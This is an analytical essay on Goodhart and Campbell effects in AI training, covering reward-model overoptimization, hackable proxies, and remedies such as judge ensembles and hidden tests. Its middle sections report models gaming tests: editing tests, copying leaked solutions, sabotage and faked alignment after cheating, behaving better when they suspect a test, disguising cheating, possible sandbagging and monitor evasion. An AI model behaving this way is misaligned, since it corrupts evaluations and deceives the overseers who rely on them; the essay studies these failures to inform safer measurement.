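In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how these effects develop in language models. Collecting human judgements at every stage was too expensive, so they instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers for the proxy score and checked the results against the gold score.

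The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates. The gain is gone at d = 4, but getting there takes about 24 million candidates. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance, compared with twice under the first, so the decline is more gradual.

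Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small changes, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. Neither formula described the proxy scores well.

Larger proxy models gave better gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with size, so researchers could predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, so larger proxies helped mainly by reducing β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

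The experiments also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or decline. A model can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds divergence without adding optimization. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

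Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal errors could not explain the decline, because such errors only make gains smaller than the scores suggest. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in other reward models, so they think the most likely explanation is that error depended on value. They acknowledge that they might have found heavy tails with a better search, or that OpenAI's reward models may have differed from the ones they tested.

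The gold model is itself a proxy for people. It had the same architecture as the smaller models and, unlike people, never gave inconsistent answers, so the exact constants may not apply to human judgements. But the same general shape has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. Wang and colleagues report that with such methods the decline can begin before the first pass through the data ends.

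In a later result they describe, reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better than simpler ones in validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them in training. Wang and colleagues call over-optimization "a structural guarantee" when the reward is a compressed version of the goal. The examples above show that this is too strong, because optimizing some imperfect proxies keeps raising the true value, however hard the search. The evidence supports expecting the true value to decline with reward models like those researchers have tested.

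### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. A developer could safely optimize such a proxy at any strength.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Rewarding all three rooms equally is also unhackable if the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which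 are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

The proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 90 percent of days (1 against 0.9), but a lower true reward (1 against 1.9). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each thing happens. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in the frequencies will usually raise one and lower the other.

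The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, which is a minor restriction. Its assumption that every policy matters is more doubtful, because training passes through relatively few. For any finite set of policies, some nontrivial pair of rewards is unhackable, though it may not be the pair a developer has. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict which policies training will reach. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy may still be safe under limited optimization.

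*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the starting model, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The normal example is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because some answers score higher than others but have lower value, yet picking high scores always beats the starting point. Only the *Correlated Proxies* definition distinguishes the normal example from the bluffs, where strict selection reduces the average value from −0.20 to −1.92.

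### Means treated as ends

Two recent groups of theorems describe agents that optimize a proxy completely. The first concerns the halfway point in Van Roy's toy problem, where an agent loses one point per step by waiting but collects a mistaken bonus for being there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define the mistake precisely. The proxy mixes the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward that someone in it can expect:

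proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value.

They prove that for any fixed β above zero, an agent that maximizes the proxy gets the worst possible true reward if the prize is large enough and the wait for another chance at it is long enough. This result depends on full optimization. With a prize of 100 and an average wait of 100 steps, an agent that always heads for the prize earns 0.97 points per step. An agent that chooses to stay at the halfway point 90 percent of the times it has the choice still earns 0.81. At 99 percent it earns nothing, and only an agent that never leaves earns −1.

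Another theorem shows how such a mixture could arise. If people choose between single moves partly by what they expect to happen next, but developers fit a reward as though people cared only about the immediate result, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. This exact result is unlikely in practice because developers collect finite data, people misjudge the future, and most comparisons involve longer sequences. The theorem about small mistakes applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding position is easy to revisit, though they have not proved this.

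### Capable agents and constrained ones

The other group of theorems is much broader. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how an agent achieves them. They assume that a designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the agent then learns how the world works and maximizes the proxy perfectly.

They compare two ignorant agents. One knows nothing and acts more or less at random, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless but fairly harmless. The other knows exactly how the world works but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange everything people care about to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it is below a threshold set between the two. They then prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain a minimum amount of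 information about the true reward:

bits of information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal gives about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would require at least 4 million choices.

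We divide by p because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. The proxy has to rank a great many outcomes correctly, because if it identified only one safe outcome, the agent might not be able to reach it. Marklund and colleagues think the data actually required far exceeds any practical dataset. They describe a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and gets rewards for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross safety limits, so the agent loosens the limits.

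Several assumptions behind this theorem are doubtful for real training. The most important is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a similar one. People's preferences do not work like this, which is why reward models are useful. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but still assume that rewards are independent between groups. A reward model also starts with information about human preferences from the text used to train its underlying network. That information counts towards the required total, so the number of human choices alone does not show whether a proxy falls short.

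The agent in the theorem is also an idealization. Developers usually stop training early, then deploy a model that no longer learns and does not explicitly maximize a reward. Marklund and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish when such systems are safe.

Their last theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that balances the proxy against a KL penalty for departing from harmless, uninformed behaviour. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimization strength lets this agent do better than the uninformed one. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. It gives no way to find the right strength and does not guarantee a large improvement. Still, it agrees with the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where limited optimization helped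 even when the proxy was poor.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

The selection effect in these examples doesn't depend on who does the searching. In Chicago, the classrooms most likely to have cheated had reported unusually large gains in test scores. If the city had rewarded only the classrooms with the largest gains, it would have selected for cheating as well as good teaching, much as a high cutoff selects for bluffs.

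But people usually search much less thoroughly than a computer that compares 60,000 answers. They also hold back for reasons unrelated to the score. Most Chicago teachers, for example, did not alter answer sheets when they could have. In the multitask model's terms, people respond partly to the true goal. A training procedure that follows only the proxy lacks this restraint unless developers add a penalty or stop training early.

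This is a difference of degree, but it can reverse the effect of using a proxy. The buggy score was the better guide with 100 candidates but worthless with 10,000. An institution that has used an indicator successfully for decades has tested it only against as much effort as people put into raising it, so its experience may be a poor guide to what happens when a machine searches much harder.

The case for a difference in kind would be stronger if more capable models made proxies fail sooner at the same optimization strength. Gao and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Both models were far weaker than current ones, though, and could affect their reward only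 by writing text for the reward model to score.

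## When a trained model can influence its own measurement

An AI agent that runs software can do more than write text for a reward model to score. It may find the answers a checker uses, change the tests, or report success to someone who cannot easily verify it.

Campbell's second law is that an indicator tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. This has two counterparts in AI. An agent that alters a test or confuses a judge makes the evaluation less reliable for everyone who uses it. Training also changes the model, so rewarding it for cheating on one kind of task may make it more likely to misbehave on others.

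The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits:

- Features: the model adds surface qualities that raise the score, such as length or flattery.
- Representations: it reaches the expected answer by a shortcut and makes up the reasoning.
- Evaluators: it exploits a judge's blind spots or conceals errors from it.
- Environments: it changes the tests, records or tools that people use to observe it.

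Changing a test alters the evaluation itself, unlike padding an answer. Wang and colleagues expect models to move down this list as they become more capable. They also warn that a judge and a model that adapt to each other during training may end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### How often models exploit their tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often OpenAI's o3 cheated when METR, an independent organisation, tested it on software and AI research tasks. The model cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large task set, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated every time. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

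These rates are probably too low. METR compared its two ways of detecting cheating in runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores found three cases, and an AI monitor that read the transcripts found four, with two cases in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. Either method alone probably misses a good share of cases, though the sample is very small.

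The model could tell that its cheating was not what people wanted. After o3 planned one of these shortcuts, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried different instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each. According to figures that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original wording, and in 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended. With so few runs the increase could be chance, but the instruction did not solve the problem. When METR presented the task as scientific research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

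Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs from five agent benchmarks, all of them successful. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not do the intended task. They count it as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed the test or misrepresented its work, and that the agent affected the grade or meant to. The table shows their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

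| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most violations involved reference solutions that had been accidentally left accessible in the benchmark. Violation rates depend heavily on such opportunities. On Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13 percent.

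Several factors may explain the sharp fall in violation rates among the newest models. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the count. This explains little of the fall for the Claude models, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. A change in the test set-up could explain more, since Luo and colleagues used existing runs and could not ensure that every model had the same access to the solutions.

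AI judges classified the runs, and the check on their accuracy was small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the AI judges matched them on all 31. But this comparison leaves out the eight runs on which the two researchers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest to classify.

Benchmarks can be gamed in many more ways than models are known to have used. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On four of the benchmarks, repeated repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10 percent.

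### What a model learns from cheating

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied what happens to a model that earns rewards this way. They took a model that had not had such training, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on some of the coding tasks Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, including on the study's own code.

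This is a more serious distortion than Campbell described. Drilling pupils for a test wastes their lessons, but it is not expected to lead them to sabotage. Wang and colleagues report that such misbehaviour can survive safety training, even though ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts led to good behaviour in chat-style tests. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, we cannot tell from the study how often this happens in normal training.

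METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. Its cheating there is evidence of what it had learned during training. A contractor such as Dorsett would have had no reason to coach pupils for a test that did not affect its fee, but a trained model can keep cheating after the reward for it is gone.

METR warns that penalising detected cheating also rewards cheating that the detector misses, and cites experiments at OpenAI in which models learned to evade a monitor. If visible cheating disappeared after such training, developers would need to look harder before concluding that the models had stopped cheating.

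### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test that gave models extremely hard cybersecurity problems but let them get the answers more easily by attacking systems outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training, but had not trained Astra on traps like this one. In a test of low-stakes warnings at work, however, Astra tried to get around the warnings in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol.

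A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than elsewhere. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it "metagaming". Metagaming becomes "oversight gaming" if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

To estimate how Astra would behave in use, OpenAI had it continue 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own records. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. On tasks where neither model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is good evidence of real improvement, but it cannot rule out that the models sometimes suspected an evaluation without mentioning it.

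Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, was more cautious. It found that about half of Astra's samples at the highest effort setting included statements that the model was being tested, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The newsletter Transformer quotes someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on some safety-related tasks.

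Changing what a model is told about its situation gives more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

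If it holds more widely, it would make test results hard to interpret. Suppose that a model cheats in 34 percent of runs that it does not recognise as tests and 7 percent of those it does, and let a be the share that it recognises. The measured rate is then

a × 7% + (1 − a) × 34%.

If the model recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a rate of about 20 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls to about 10 percent, although behaviour outside tests has not changed.

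Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that the company raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

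### A conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang propose a theory of when an agent would begin to damage its own evaluation. In what they call the "Goodhart regime", the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort towards what it covers. In the "Campbell regime", the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess, so the evaluation covers less. They conjecture that an agent enters the Campbell regime when its capability, which they treat as a budget of effort, passes a threshold.

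Suppose that x hours of work earn a reward of 10√x points, and that each hour spent hiding mistakes earns one point but reduces the true value to the developer by half a point. An extra hour of work earns about 5/√x points, which is more than one point until x reaches 25.

| Hours available | Spent on work | Spent hiding mistakes | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
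| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 25 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| 65 | 25 | 40 | 90 | 30 |

Beyond 25 hours, a more capable agent earns more reward but benefits the developer less. Wang and Huang call this a "capability trap" and connect it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. In their version, the agent's objective stays the same and only its budget grows.

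Wang and Huang prove that an agent neglects uncovered qualities under a fixed evaluation, but they do not prove that the threshold or the trap exists. They argue that a weak agent gains more from working than from any manipulation, but that each further unit of work is worth less, so manipulation eventually becomes the better use of effort. They acknowledge that a complete proof would need to show how the difference between the returns to work and to manipulation changes as capability grows. Without that, the returns might cross several times.

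The conclusion also depends on how many points the agent gains for the time it spends on manipulation. If m hours of hiding mistakes added 2√m points in the example, the agent would spend about 4 percent of its time hiding mistakes at every level of capability, and there would be no threshold.

They also assume that an evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, because more complex work is harder to assess. This is plausible for a large software project, but a program that checks formal proofs handles a long proof as reliably as a short one, and developers can also use more capable models as judges.

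To test the conjecture, researchers would need models that differ in capability but have the same training incentives, tasks and judge. They could use an audit measure to find how often the judge was wrong, and estimate how much of each model's effort affected only the verdict. If there is a threshold, weaker models should show no such effort and stronger ones a growing amount. A constant share, or a gradual rise from the weakest model upwards, would be evidence against the conjecture.

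Existing evidence does not fit the theory neatly. In the 2024 experiment where RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to detect, the models were much weaker than current ones, so any capability threshold for that kind of damage must be low. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the newest models cheated less than their predecessors. This is not a clean test either, because the newer models differed in training as well as capability, and copying an exposed solution doesn't weaken the evaluation.

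### Compared with schools and hospitals

Training can turn a rare trick into a common one. Suppose a model stumbles on a way to cheat once in 10,000 attempts. A training run with a million attempts would produce about 100 cases to reward. A teacher who gave one exam a year for 30 years would have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding an equally rare trick by luck. Teachers don't search at random, and they can tell each other what works, but they still get far fewer chances to learn from the results.

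Copies of one model also share its faults. If 100 teachers each have an independent 5 percent chance of cheating, about five will cheat, and investigators can compare them with the rest, as Jacob and Levitt did in Chicago. If 100 agents are copies of one model, and that model has a 5 percent chance of having learned to cheat in training, the expected number of cheats is still five, but usually none will cheat and occasionally all 100 will. Real copies do not behave identically on every run, but a shared fault can appear in all of them at once, including a copy acting as the judge.

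A school can abolish a bonus and keep its teachers, but developers who remove a faulty reward must also train the model further or go back to an earlier version, because the reward has already shaped it.

Developers can save a model at any stage, retrain it with a different reward, and compare the results. They can also repeat a task hundreds of times with one change. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Researchers who studied England's hospital targets could not rerun the same years without star ratings, so they had to compare England with Scotland and Wales.

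Developers can also repair a test and try it again. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected solution in one task, then replayed the recorded cheating, which no longer worked. But another copy of the protected material remained, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed that copy, further attempts did not reach the material. In a different task, three models had passed by looking up the answer. Once the researchers blocked network access, only one new attempt succeeded, which showed the task's difficulty more accurately.

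Evaluators can also inspect some of a model's reasoning, whereas a school inspector can't read what a teacher was thinking during an exam. METR designed a classifier for OpenAI to run on o3's reasoning from 2,752 past queries, and METR's reviewers confirmed that it correctly identified plans to cheat. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), four leading companies gave METR access that year to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. But the advantage of being able to read a model's reasoning may be shrinking. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, includes less incriminating information in it, and can do more without writing any reasoning.

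Wang and Huang go further and describe AI agents as ideal subjects for economic experiments, with precisely controllable preferences and perfectly replicable behaviour. Developers control the reward and the computing budget, but not exactly what a model learns from them. Repeating a test also cannot correct for a model that recognises it, because even a thousand runs would only give a very precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

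### Professional norms and trained character

METR paid people according to their scores on its tasks, yet it knows of only one who cheated the way models do. In rare cases, people used easier methods, such as starting the clock late, and METR acknowledges that more might have cheated in clever ways if those methods had been unavailable. Some may also have feared getting caught. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but people seem to have shown restraint that o3 did not.

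Professional norms work partly through conscience and partly through colleagues, licences and reputations. Copies of a model have no separate careers to lose, so anything closely resembling these norms in a model would have to be part of its character, the dispositions it carries from one situation to another.

There is some evidence that training can produce such dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models that learned to give thoughtful ethical advice also behaved better in situations unlike their training examples. Astra's restraint in the cybersecurity test may be another example. In Anthropic's 2025 study, learning to cheat at coding also made a model's other behaviour worse, which would be unlikely unless the two had something in common.

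A model may break a norm even when it can state it. o3 cheated even though it could say that its plan went against the user's intention. In the transcripts that the AI Security Institute selected as most likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what its task allowed but still often went beyond it.

A norm should also hold when nobody is watching. Claude's constitution, which cheema quotes, asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Fable 5.2 did not meet this standard on the task that peralice tried. It also said that some of its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, which made the cheating harder to notice. By contrast, METR had found o3 quite open about what it was doing.

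Wang and Huang's model can help us think about how much an AI's character could achieve. When λ, the evaluation's influence on behaviour, was ½, the teacher split ten hours into eight and two. With λ = 0.1, the split is about 5.5 and 4.5, and almost none of the true value is lost. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, but this is difficult if the AI treats any observation as a possible test.

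They also describe better evaluation and better character as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, but their own inequality implies the reverse. If the evaluation covered everything with the right weights, a teacher with no conscience would still divide the hours ideally, so character would add nothing. Character matters most where the evaluation covers least, which is also where developers have the most trouble checking whether they have trained it successfully.

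## Remedies from social measurement and how well they carry over

Institutions that find a corrupted indicator usually change how they measure, or how much depends on the result. Campbell suggested several of these changes in 1976, and AI developers now use versions of most of them. A remedy that worked on teachers or hospital managers may still fail in AI training, because optimization is much more likely to find the measure's weaknesses.

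### Several imperfect indicators

Replacing one indicator with another often replaces one distortion with another. Campbell describes an employment office whose staff rushed through interviews when managers counted cases handled. Counting placements instead led staff to concentrate on the people who were easiest to place. Using both counts might discourage both behaviours, since rushed interviews produce few placements. Campbell assumed, like many others, that using several indicators would reduce the problem if everyone recognised that each was imperfect.

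He noted that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote about performance measures in 1956, doubted this. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, Ridgway discussed cases where single, multiple and composite measures had all harmed an organisation's overall performance. Adding measures also does not help with work that none of them covers.

The AI counterpart is a reward ensemble, in which several reward models or AI judges score each answer and the developer combines their scores, often by averaging. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

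σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If judges' errors are unrelated, averaging ten judges' scores cuts the error variance to a tenth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation ρ above zero, the variance never falls below ρσ², where σ² is a single judge's error variance, however many judges the developer adds. Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimated in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

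This matters more as the search gets larger. If a developer picks the best of K answers and the average error has variance v, Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors with light tails, the chosen answer's score will on average overstate its quality by at most

√(2v × log K),

leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 doubles log K, so the developer would have to halve v to keep the same limit. At a correlation of 0.56, going from four judges to infinitely many reduces v by only a sixth.

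Disagreement among the judges does not reveal the errors they share. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 with every judge 3 points too generous, and the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can tell such cases apart without further assumptions.

They also tested panels of up to five judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 test problems, and for 37 percent of the problems at least one attempt was correct. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct attempt for only 10 percent of the problems, about three percentage points more than single judges managed. More elaborate ways of combining scores were not clearly better.

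*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why ensembles help only up to a point. It treats each reward model as a random draw from all those a training process might produce. As a developer averages more of them, the results of training approach what the average of all possible draws would give, and the remaining difference shrinks with the square root of the number of models. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal if that average equals the true reward, but if the whole process favours flattery, adding more models does not remove that bias.

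Their guarantee also weakens quickly as optimization gets stronger. In the worst case, the remaining difference is proportional to e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With M = 1, halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises this factor from 7.4 to 109. Keeping the same guarantee would take more than 200 times as many reward models. Real ensembles may do much better than this worst case, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test.

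Experiments agree with the theory on shared errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs (the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in later training. Even the separately pretrained members shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined verdict of several evaluators at first became more accurate at school mathematics, but with further training its accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same pattern had occurred with a single evaluator.

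### An audit measure without stakes

Comparing the gains on Texas's own test with results on a national test that carried no rewards showed how much to discount those gains. AI developers hold back tests for the same purpose.

Hidden tests are less useful for catching cheats than one might expect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. It tried to detect this cheating with hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited files, and compared the results with human review. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. One likely reason is that honest programs with bugs can fail hidden tests too. Hidden tests still keep hard-coded programs from passing, which is mainly what the Office of Economic Opportunity wanted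 from its separate test after Texarkana.

Developers can spoil an audit measure without training a model on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly. If the versions make their mistakes independently, their scores on a hidden test of 400 questions will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, and the best score will be about 74 percent on average. If the company releases the top version because of its score, it has selected on the audit measure, and that version would probably score about 70 percent on a fresh test.

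A test with 10,000 questions would reduce this gain from luck to less than one point. The longer test would not help if some versions were better at exploiting a flaw in the questions, because selection would favour those versions.

According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway argued that even measures meant only for information affect behaviour, because people tend to read them as defining the important parts of a job. In an AI company, the people who see the results of a hidden test also design the next training run, and they will probably keep changing the training until those results improve. The hidden test then influences training even though the model is never rewarded for its performance on it. A company can limit this by keeping one test that nobody consults until the decisions are final, but each such test works only once.

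### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator discovered the coaching in Texarkana. In a later study of performance contracting, the Seattle Teachers' Union acted as the watchdog. The union was well placed to do so, since its members were already in the schools and had an interest in finding fault with firms paid to do teachers' work. Campbell wanted institutions to make such checks permanent.

METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have a similar role in AI. They have less reason than a developer to overlook a model's faults, and METR's tests produced some of the clearest evidence that o3 cheated. But they usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas the teachers could see what was happening in their own schools. Outside evaluators also can't prevent a model from recognising a test, a problem that limited what Apollo could conclude about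 GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor's independence from a company does not guarantee sound measurements. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families, neither of which belonged to the panels they were testing. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Two auditors using different judges could easily reach opposite conclusions on the open-ended questions.

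Errors in an outside judge can also make a panel look worse than it is. If the outside judge rates an answer two points too low, every member of the panel appears to rate it two points too high. The estimate that four judges were worth only 1.5 came from a comparison with a single outside judge, so the true figure may be higher.

Two outside measures can solve this if their errors are unrelated. Let e be the panel's true error, and a and b the errors of the two outside measures. The panel's apparent errors are then e − a and e − b. If a and b average zero and are unrelated to each other and to e, then

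average of (e − a) × (e − b) = average of e².

Afrin and Shihab recommend using two measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and an AI judge. Even then, estimating the error precisely takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, their method for guaranteeing a maximum loss gave no useful limit, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Lower stakes

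Campbell wanted researchers to evaluate only policies that other places could adopt, and to refuse to evaluate individual administrators, pupils or welfare recipients. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that he also recommended it "out of cowardice", because people can sabotage an evaluation when their careers depend on it. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for weak bonuses supports lower stakes even when everyone is honest, because people divide their effort among tasks and a strong bonus draws it away from those that aren't measured.

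A model has no career to protect, but a developer can reduce how strongly the score shapes its behaviour. The usual method is a penalty on divergence from the starting model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy writes each answer with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/λ).

A small λ means a weak penalty and strong optimization. An answer that the reward model overrates gains an extra factor of e^(error/λ). Suppose ordinary answers all score 0 and are worth 0, while one answer in 1,000 scores 2 but is worth −1.

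| Penalty λ | Share of bad answers after training | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 75% | −0.75 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −1.00 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from a faulty proxy grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. In the example, the loss grows this way at first, then levels off because no answer is worth less than −1. The extra weight on overrated answers keeps growing exponentially, so a penalty that looks safe can be close to one that is not.

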